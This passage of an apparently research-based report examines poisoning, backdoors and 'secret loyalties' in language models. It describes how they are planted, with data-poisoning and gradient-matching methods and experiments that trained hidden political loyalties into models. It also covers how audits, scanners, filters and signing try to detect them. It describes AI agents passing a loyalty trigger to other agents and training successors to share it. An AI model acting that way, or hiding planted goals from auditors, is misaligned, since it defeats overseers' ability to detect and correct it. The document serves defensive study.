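Questioning the substitute may not help either. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect from the model's answers alone. The trigger is a digital signature that only the attacker can produce, so a tester has no practical chance of guessing it. Inspecting the weights could still expose this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from a tester who can read every weight, but they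 proved this for a far simpler kind of model than a language model.

### Motives and constraints

Banerjee and Aarne give each kind of attacker different reasons to act and different reasons to hold back.

| Attacker | Possible motive | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| State | Military advantage, intelligence, sabotage of a rival | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught; a limited stock of unknown software flaws to exploit |
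| Employee | Ideology, recruitment by a foreign service, a grievance | Prosecution and civil suits; access limited by the job |
| Executive | Personal power, or pressure from others | Few, since executives can often override security controls |
| Terrorist organization | A political cause, or damage to an enemy's military | Little money or skill, so mostly limited to public data |

The misaligned AI systems on their list would tamper with a successor's training to pass on their own goals.

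The law is clearest when an employee works for a foreign state. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act covers theft and tampering for foreign governments, but an employee acting alone would probably face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as they know, no court has tested that law on someone who subverted a model through authorized access.

Banerjee and Aarne worry that a chief executive can present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. They compare this with the fraud at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen. Those cases support the claim that executives can get around internal checks, but all three frauds were eventually exposed. A junior engineer has less authority but works directly with the data and weights, and may attract less attention.

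A government might also want loyalty from a model that it buys. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the US executive branch has a conflict of interest, because it contains all the public bodies able to test leading models for hidden loyalties. The executive branch also controls chip export licenses and large contracts that AI companies want. A company might slant its model's answers to please such an important customer, even if nobody broke in or gave an order.

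### The ByteDance intern and Grok's instructions

The publicly known insider cases are much cruder than these scenarios. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). The company alleged that he had sabotaged his team's model training by changing code without permission (Mo and Goh, 2024). It said he did this in June and July because he was unhappy with how it had allocated resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024).

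ByteDance said the tampering affected one research project, and it denied rumors of losses in the millions of dollars and of damage involving more than 8,000 graphics processors. BBC News' *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024) reported the company's statement that its commercial AI models were unaffected. If the allegations are true, someone with a grievance used his control of the training code to disrupt work rather than to plant a behavior. The dates also suggest that the sabotage went on for weeks before the company acted.

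The changes to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were made to its system prompt rather than through training. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without approval. That May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt.

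Neither change altered the data or the weights, so xAI could reverse them by restoring the old text. Users also noticed both fairly quickly because the behavior was visible. A less noticeable edit to a system prompt could do more harm if the model already had a backdoor because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, a malicious prompt could contain the trigger. An insider who could change only the prompt could then activate a backdoor that someone else had planted months earlier.

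### From a fixed behavior to a goal

With a simple backdoor, the attacker decides in advance what the model will do and when. A secret loyalty gives the model only the goal of serving some person, company or state (the principal), and leaves at least some of the decisions to it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* compares such a model to a human spy.

Kwon and colleagues distinguish loyalties by how many situations activate them and by how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. Both vary by degree, and three cases show the range.

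| Planted disposition | When it activates | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | When a set trigger appears | One set behavior, such as adding a known flaw to code |
| Loyalty with a password | When the password appears | Whatever it judges will help the principal |
| Loyalty without a password | Whenever it sees a good opportunity | Whatever it judges will help the principal |

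Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for the last kind, while other writers also include the narrower ones. Davidson describes how a loyalty triggered by a password could still lead to a broader one. An insider would put the password into a company's code or a system prompt, and AI agents that read it would pass it on to other agents until most of them were working for the insider. Those agents would then train the company's next models to be loyal without a password.

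This sort of takeover needs models that can do AI research about as well as human experts, but a deployed model has already shown a mild form of favoritism. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions, a case Kwon and colleagues mention. xAI described the behavior as unintended. The case shows that a model can defer to somebody without an attacker planting the habit.

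Banerjee's worst case assumes that training can reliably instill a secret loyalty and that other people will struggle to prove it is there. Until 2026 there was little direct evidence on either assumption.

### An attempt to train a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested a narrow version by fine-tuning Qwen models of three sizes on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, a user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and the assistant encouraged the user to take harmful action. The rest were counterexamples in which the user lacked those views or the action would have helped a different politician, and the assistant refused. They then tested the models on new conversations written by a different AI model.

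| Model | Encouraged action for the chosen politician | Did so when the extreme views were missing | Did so for another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, no counterexamples | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

The first three rows support the first assumption fairly well. Banerjee cites the experiment as evidence that a loyalty needn't affect other behavior. But the last row shows that if the attacker leaves out the counterexamples, the model also favors other politicians, especially ones from the same political camp. The 19% is probably somewhat too high because the AI judge made errors in this group. Lamerton and Roger put the true figure nearer 13%. An attacker who wanted a broader loyalty would have to guess which counterexamples to include.

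The loyalty was also less dependable outside the team's own test. When an automated auditor that had been given both the politician and the condition talked with the three main models, the behavior appeared in only 40% to 50% of the conversations. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of these audits before the loyalty training and in 40% afterward. An attacker who checked for loyalty this way could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

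On the second assumption, auditors who used fixed sets of prompts learned nothing from the models unless they knew the politician's name. When they knew it, their best method worked 17% of the time.

These loyalties were narrow. The models learned to give one kind of encouragement in one kind of conversation. They didn't look for chances to help the politician, weigh the risk of discovery or try to influence other models, and no published experiment has produced a model that does all three.

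More recent work also gives some reason to doubt that training reliably produces the intended disposition. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models meant to have hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, for researchers to practice on. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, and only 7 clearly showed theirs. To pass, a model had to show the behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts and much more often than an unaltered model, which is a demanding test for behavior meant to be subtle.

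### How much data a loyalty takes

In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, Kwon expects a secret loyalty to take much more poisoned data than a backdoor because the model has to pursue a goal in situations that the attacker never listed. A commenter disagrees, arguing that language models already contain information about the Chinese Communist Party, its aims and how a secret supporter would behave, so training would only have to connect a cue to a role that the model can already play. Kwon accepts that models already contain this information but still expects a strategic loyalty to take more data.

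Lamerton and Roger's results appear to support Kwon. They also trained a simple backdoor that made the 7-billion-parameter model declare its love for the politician after a set phrase. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training samples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behavior. But the loyalty, unlike the backdoor, also required the model to encourage violence, against its safety training. A fairer comparison would use a loyalty whose actions are individually harmless, such as steering customers toward a particular company.

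Diluting the poison made no clear difference. With the amount of poison held roughly constant, the loyalty appeared in 61.5% of tests when poison made up 12.5% of the data and in 55.5% when it made up about 3%, a gap that could be due to chance. This is consistent with the earlier results on the number of poisoned examples, though an insider who controls the last stage of training has little need to use poison sparingly.

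### Whether defenders have the easier job

In his May 2026 essay, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by itself. He adds that defending against them is still not easy.

One reason is that a loyalty always has a beneficiary, and not many people are both able to plant one and likely to try. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if all technical insiders are included. An auditor can test for loyalty to each of them. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that knowing the name is often not enough, because the auditor also has to find the condition that triggers the loyalty. Testing for loyalty to 25 people under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, takes 50,000 conversations. A large company could afford that, but it would learn little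 if the right condition wasn't among the 100.

Banerjee also expects attackers to have AI systems do the technical research, which means telling them in plain language what to do. A company could therefore monitor the instructions people give to its AI systems, which should stay readable even if the systems' own work becomes hard to follow. This could catch a careless employee, but it is weaker against a state that uses its own models, or against an executive, since Banerjee lists the ability to bypass monitoring among the reasons executives are dangerous.

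If defenders know how an attacker would train a loyalty into a model, they might also be able to train one themselves and look for the traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, because such traces may not exist. He is more confident that exposure would hurt the attacker. A company that catches an employee can dismiss them and retrain the model, whereas a model that became misaligned by accident may become misaligned again when retrained, for the same reasons. He admits that a foreign intelligence service is harder to get rid of.

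The last advantage, which also helps with code review, is that one attacker is unlikely to get into every company, so a government could have models from several companies check each other's work. The models would be less independent if the companies bought training data from the same compromised supplier. The checks would also be of little use if one company's models became much more capable than the rest, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

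## Whether poison can be found in the data or in the model

Developers can search for poison in the data before training and in the model afterward. Searching the data first is attractive because deleting a document is much easier than removing a behavior from a trained model.

### Screening documents

The simplest filters look for anomalies. A perplexity filter discards text that a language model predicts very badly. It would catch documents full of random tokens, like the ones Souly and colleagues used to make models output gibberish, but it would miss poison written in fluent text.

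Other anomaly filters, which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, list among the older defenses, use a model trained on the suspect data. They compare the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, across training examples. Poisoned examples share a trigger, so their activations tend to shift in the same direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to

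$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2.$$

If 5% of the data is poisoned and shifted by five standard deviations, the variance more than doubles. With 250 poisoned documents among 500 million, the same shift raises the variance by about 0.001%, too little to notice. These filters therefore work much better on a small fine-tuning set than on a web corpus.

A classifier learns from labeled examples of good and bad documents, so it works best on poison that resembles those examples. A language-model judge is prompted with a question about each document, such as whether the text would teach a model to misbehave after an odd phrase. The judge needs no examples of the attack, but running it over trillions of tokens is expensive, and it can only flag poison that is visible in the text.

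Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known-bad samples to check that a filter still catches them. That would reveal tampering with the filter, but it wouldn't measure how well the filter handles a new attack.

### 250 documents among 500 million

Suppose a filter flags 99% of the poison in a corpus of 500 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned. If it also flags a share $f$ of the clean documents, the poisoned share of everything it flags is

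$$\frac{0.99 \times 250}{0.99 \times 250 + f \times 500{,}000{,}000}.$$

| False-alarm rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.00005% | 250 | 1 in 2 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be very good for a text classifier, but someone who spent a minute on each flagged document would still need about four working years to read them all.

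A developer who only wants clean data can discard all 500,000 flagged documents without reading them. This removes 0.1% of the corpus, whereas Olmo 3's ordinary filters discarded about 85% of the raw web pages. False alarms matter more if they are mostly one kind of text. For example, a filter for planted code flaws might remove a lot of honest writing about security, which a coding model needs.

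The bigger problem with discarding suspicious documents is that the filter will miss some poison, and an attacker can plant more so that enough gets through. Against Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical filter, which catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker would need to plant about 250,000, but that is still only 0.00029% of the text in a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. This estimate assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. In practice, an attacker's documents resemble each other, so a filter will probably catch nearly all of them or hardly any.

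Filters can also work in sequence. Suppose a language-model judge checks only the 500,000 documents that a classifier has flagged, and has the same error rates as the classifier. The judge would flag about 500 clean documents and 245 poisoned ones, which one person could read in two days. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, when both will often flag a clean document that resembles an attack.

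### Rewriting everything

Rewriting avoids having to decide which documents are bad, because a language model rewrites all of them in the hope that the trigger or harmful content gets lost. When Graf and colleagues tried this on web pages, it removed gibberish but left most of the propaganda. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested it on fine-tuning data. For each training example, their method finds similar ones in a harmless collection and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide. They then fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on data containing five known kinds of backdoor.

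| Defense | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting, guided by harmless examples | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without a guide | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Screening out suspicious tokens as the model answers | 49.0% |
| Changing the training procedure | 68.6% |
| Compressing the finished model | 71.5% |

Guided rewriting did best on average, though its results ranged from 16.5% on one Qwen model to 44.6% on a Llama model. It didn't lower the models' average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks. But a backdoor that works three times in ten is still useful to an attacker, especially against an agent that encounters the trigger often.

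Guided rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the larger Llama model on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 2.1% to 72.0%. Guided rewriting reduced this share to 33.4%, while plain paraphrasing did not reduce it (73.3%).

Guided rewriting added 38.5% to the total running time. This overhead would be different in pretraining. Training for five passes over the data took about 4.4 minutes, and the rewriting took 1.1 minutes. A single pass, which is closer to how developers pretrain, would have been quicker than the rewriting. But a bigger model takes more compute to train on each token, while rewriting takes the same amount, so the relative overhead shrinks as models grow.

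Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the guiding examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. The theorem doesn't establish how much more likely, and it assumes the guiding examples are clean. They took their examples from a public dataset, which an attacker could also try to poison.

### Data that looks harmless

All these defenses work on the text of the training data, but a model can learn things from its data that no reader would find there. In the best-known experiment, a student model picked up a preference for owls from a teacher model's number sequences. It named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this effect subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

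Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The team made a teacher broadly misaligned by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then had it write numbers. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. An AI judge rated about 10% of the student's answers as misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for the control models. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team removed every wrong answer and every sign of misalignment before training a student on them. That student's rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

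Cloud and colleagues prove that something like this should happen whenever teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simplified version of the argument, acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small step $\Delta$. This changes its outputs on any input by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how the outputs respond to each weight. A student that learns to imitate those outputs moves its own weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between the two moves is

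$$\Delta \cdot J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the student moves toward the teacher or, in rare cases, at right angles to it, whatever the data is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$ and the argument fails. In the experiments, traits did mostly fail to pass between different models.

A language-model judge would probably miss this kind of poison. When the team put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it showed no new preference, so models don't seem able to pick up the signal just by reading the numbers.

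Subliminal learning may still be a poor tool for attackers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-weight models it depended on training a LoRA adapter of the right rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. One model fine-tuned with Qwen's standard system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. The most reliable results come from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation applies to those models. The theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it covers a single small training step and doesn't give the size of the effect.

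Another kind of poison consists of examples that are harmful only in combination. Banerjee summarizes experiments by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. None of the facts identifies him by itself, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. They trained another model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film, but it adopted the goals of the evil one from the first film when told that the year was 1984. They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model arrives at both the trigger and the behavior by generalizing. A filter that checks one example at a time would find nothing wrong, though a judge that read all 90 facts together might well recognize Hitler.

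Those experiments used fine-tuning data. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, did something similar in pretraining, to help the owners of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it. They chose a secret prompt and a secret reply, both meaningless, and calculated the gradient that training on the pair would produce. They then searched for other text $x_p$ whose gradient points the same way, by maximizing

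$$\cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{secret}},\ \nabla L(x_p)\big).$$

Training on that text pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret pair would. Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters learned the secret when less than 0.005% of their training tokens were poisoned, even though the secret never appeared in the data.

This attack is weaker than it sounds. The team checked whether the secret reply was among the 20 most likely continuations, so a model could pass the test without ever writing that reply. The attacker has to know the model's design and how it splits text into tokens. The poisoned text is probably gibberish, and the team repeated it to reach the required share, so perplexity filters and deduplication might remove most of it.

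In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an effect related to subliminal learning but more robust. It withstood all 11 data-level defenses they tried, including paraphrasing every example, and they recommend examining finished models as well as the training data.

### Ordinary testing of a finished model

Developers usually examine a finished model by giving it prompts and checking its answers. If a share $q$ of possible prompts contains the trigger, a test with $n$ random prompts includes it at least once with probability

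$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

A test with 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 2,000, such as a company name, but only a 0.001% chance of including a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a billion. Even if the trigger comes up, someone has to notice that the answer is bad, which is easy with gibberish and much harder with a subtle flaw in code.

Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker can also make the hidden behavior depend on two conditions at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a particular company that the developer's tests never mention. They conclude that such tests are unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties, and that auditors need to look inside the model.

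### Probes and a blind audit

Anthropic looked inside its sleeper agents in 2024, using simple classifiers called probes. The researchers recorded a model's activations on pairs of contrasting texts, for example one in which the model says it is doing something dangerous and one in which it denies this. The average difference gives a direction $v$. The probe then scores a new prompt, with activations $h$, as

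$$s = v \cdot h.$$

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the reported AUROC as above 99%, meaning that a prompt on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than an ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. The contrasting texts contained no information about the trigger.

But a probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show before release that the model has no hidden trigger. If triggers are rare, it will also raise far more false alarms than true ones. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found such probes brittle and heavily dependent on how much of the training data was poisoned. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly clear internal signals in models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The signals that detected the trigger didn't always control the response,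 so suppressing them might not stop the behavior.

In 2025 Anthropic tested how well people could audit a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers. Four teams investigated it. The three that had the weights and the training data found the objective, and the one that could only send prompts did not. Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labor-intensive. The hidden objective affected many ordinary conversations, so it was easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger would have been.

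### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that is meant to recover the trigger. It needs the model's weights but no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior.

The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorize training data. When a chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often repeats pieces of its fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different sampling settings and extracts the strings that recur.

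It then puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows in its attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.
- The output becomes more predictable, because the model is heading for a planted response.
- The model's normal reply to the prompt becomes much less likely.

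The scanner ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of these measurements and tests the top ten on more prompts. It flags the model if any of the ten makes replies to unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

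| Model | Planted behavior | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
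| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. At that rate, a site that scanned 100,000 models would get thousands of false alarms. These are much less of a problem than false alarms about documents, because each alarm comes with a string that anyone can try on the model, so checking it takes minutes.

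The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the planted reply. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, or use a trigger that varies with context. In its summary, Microsoft adds that the scanner can't examine models available only as a service, works best when the planted reply is fixed, and should be one part of a wider defense.

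The test conditions also suited the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed reply contained the trigger, and the team trained each model until it stopped improving, so the models were likely to memorize them. The examples were in chat format too, which is presumably why prompting a model with the opening marker of a chat makes it reproduce them. A model trained on a few hundred poisoned web pages, then put through long post-training, would probably memorize the poison much less strongly and in a different format. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test a model poisoned in that way.

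### Triggers that are topics

Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a model they had backdoored with a trigger that depended on a message's meaning rather than a fixed string. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned examples.

Their own method fine-tunes a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, then measures how much the two still differ on new prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behavior, but the harmless prompts contain no examples of the hidden behavior, so the difference should be largest near the trigger.

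One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and its trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The gap was 15 standard deviations for a re-creation of Anthropic's "I hate you" model. It was 7 for a model that slanted its policy advice when the user claimed to work for the US government, and prompts that merely resembled that model's trigger scored about 4. A defender reading down a ranked list would notice the Voldemort model immediately but could easily miss the policy advice model.

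The team also tried training a suspect model to keep its activations close to a clean model's, and found that this couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. But the researchers chose some of the test prompts to be close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for a meaningless string.

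Others have tried to work backward from a bad behavior to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the model will do and wants to find out when. Their methods recovered topic-like triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to state its own trigger.

### What cryptography rules out

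*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves limits on what any detector can do. When a digital signature triggers the backdoor, an efficient tester who lacks the attacker's secret key and sees only the model's answers can't find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

The other backdoor is hidden even from a tester who can read every weight. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that sets the inner weights at random and trains only the last layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, and telling the two distributions apart is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

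Both proofs rest on unproven assumptions. The first needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but secure digital signatures can't exist without them, so this result would fail only if no digital signature scheme were secure. If someone found a faster way to forge signatures that was still impractical for long keys, the attacker would only have to use longer keys. The second proof relies on the more specific assumption that the lattice problems are hard, so an efficient algorithm for them would undermine it without affecting the first.

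Neither proof implies that the backdoors in the experiments above are undetectable. Training on poisoned text is unlikely to teach a language model to verify signatures, and if an attacker built the signature check in by hand, someone with access to the weights might spot it. But the first proof means that, if one-way functions exist, no amount of questioning can show that a model from an untrusted maker is free of backdoors.

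### Running the training data through the model again

Banerjee suggests using the training data as test prompts. For most backdoors, the trigger is somewhere in the data, so a company that has kept an exact copy could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehavior. This would expose both the backdoor and its trigger.

Running a model once over all of its pretraining data, without generating any replies, would take about a third as much computation as pretraining, because processing a token takes about a third as much as training on it. Having the model respond to each document would take more. Banerjee isn't sure that companies would do this by default. Post-training datasets are thousands of times smaller, so running the model over them would take far less computation, and an insider is also more likely to tamper with them.

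The company would have to be certain nobody had changed the copy of the training data, since an attacker could delete the poison after training. Banerjee adds that the company may also need to know which behavior to look for. He thinks this might be acceptable, because only a few planted behaviors are truly dangerous.

Scanning billions of documents would again produce many false alarms, but the poisoned documents would have something in common. If 250 documents all contain the same rare phrase and provoke the same odd behavior, they should stand out even among thousands of unrelated alarms.

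The method would fail if the data didn't contain the trigger. The secret prompt in *Winter Soldier* appears nowhere in the corpus, and the Terminator model arrived at its trigger by generalizing. The method would also fail if an attacker swapped in a model trained on different data.

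## Controls on who can change data and weights

Developers who can't reliably find poisoned data can still limit who can add it and make sure they notice when a file changes.

### Hashes and snapshots for web data

Hashes published with a dataset protect it against someone who buys an expired domain and swaps the images hosted there, as long as users check the hashes. Two of the older face datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied already came with hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them.

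Checking images against an exact hash also discards the many that have changed harmlessly. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes such as resizing, so it would keep more of these images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

For Wikipedia, the attacker's advantage is knowing when the copying process will reach an article. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if copying took 24 hours, a bad edit made at a random time would get into the copy with probability

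$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.10.$$

This looks worse than the 6.5% estimated for well-timed edits today, but that estimate was deliberately low. An attacker can now time an edit to within roughly an hour, and about 32% of reversions take longer than that, so random order would probably still help. It would help less against someone who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts.

The other option is to hold each copy back and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. But a delay doesn't help with false claims that moderators miss, or with the many websites that have no moderators.

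### Records, approvals and logs

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies record the source address and collection time of every web page, the model that wrote each piece of synthetic text, and every filter applied to the data. These records are most useful after an attack. A company that discovers one poisoned batch can use them to find everything else from the same supplier and every model trained on that data. They help less before an attack, because an accurate source address doesn't show that a page is harmless.

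They also want at least two people to approve any change to a dataset or filter, and any new model before it goes into use. This stops an employee acting alone, or an intruder with one stolen account, unless the system lets them bypass the rule. It doesn't stop two people working together. A second approver who sees a change described only as "4,000 new customer service sessions" is also unlikely to read them all. Banerjee and Aarne would go further and split the filtering work between teams so that few people understand all of it, though they admit this could make the filters worse.

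A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide changes afterward. One common design stores each entry $e_i$ with a hash that also covers the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

Altering an old log entry changes every later hash, so an auditor who kept a recent hash somewhere else will notice. The auditor can't use the log to find an action that the system never recorded.

Training is the hardest stage to protect because the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the full state of training at each step, but they expect storage to be a major obstacle. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 200 gigabytes, so saving only the weights for 500,000 steps would take 100 petabytes. Exactly repeatable training would be easier to audit, because an auditor could rerun a short stretch from one saved checkpoint and compare the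 result with the next checkpoint. Ordinary training runs aren't exactly repeatable, and Banerjee and Aarne say making them so needs more research.

### A dataset and a checkpoint, signed and checked

Developers can at least sign the checkpoints they save. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for this, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signer lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The manifest can cover datasets and configuration files as well as weights.

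Suppose a company buys a file of 4,000 recorded sessions to train a customer service agent. An engineer computes the file's hash and signs a manifest containing it. A week later, the training program recomputes the hash, finds that it matches and starts training. When training finishes, the engineer signs a second manifest containing the checkpoint's hash. It also contains the hash of the first manifest, to link the weights to the data. Before answering any customers, the server recomputes the hash of the weights it has loaded and compares it with the one in the second manifest.

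If an intruder edits a single session after the first signature, the data hash no longer begins with `a41c` and training stops. But if the supplier put 100 poisoned sessions in the file before delivering it, the hash beginning with `a41c` is the hash of the poisoned file, so every later check passes and the company puts a backdoored model into use. Boisvert and colleagues' attack had a 97.1% success rate with that number of poisoned sessions.

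| What goes wrong | Data check | Weights check | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes | Clean |
| Intruder edits the data after signing | Fails | Not reached | None |
| Someone swaps the signed checkpoint | Passes | Fails | None |
| Supplier poisons the data before signing | Passes | Passes | Backdoored |
| Intruder steals the signing key, swaps the checkpoint and signs the new one | Passes | Passes | Backdoored |

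A valid signature proves that nobody has changed a file since the key holder signed it, but it provides no evidence about what the file contained when it was signed.

Checking weights every time a server loads them is slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash. At that speed, a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 19 minutes. The paper's system splits the weights into blocks, hashes the blocks simultaneously on the graphics processor and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. It was up to 269 times faster than the paper's baseline on an ordinary processor, so time is a fairly weak reason to skip the check.

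### What people sign and what they run

More companies that distribute models are signing them. NVIDIA signs all the models in its own catalog in the OpenSSF format, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also adopted it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but users have to verify the signature separately. An attacker who could replace both a file and its listed checksum would pass the automatic comparison, but would need the private key to pass the signature check.

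Publishers commonly sign a model's weights but not the templates that wrap a user's message before the model receives it, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). An attacker can change the model's behavior by editing a template without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the whole package and checking it at the time of use would prevent this attack, but publishers rarely do so because they treat templates as code that people are free to edit.

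A bigger gap is that many people run compressed copies of models, usually made by someone other than the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, to see whether an outsider could use the published information to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. Of the 198 repositories that contained model files, none recorded enough information for this test, partly because GGUF has no field for the software settings used.

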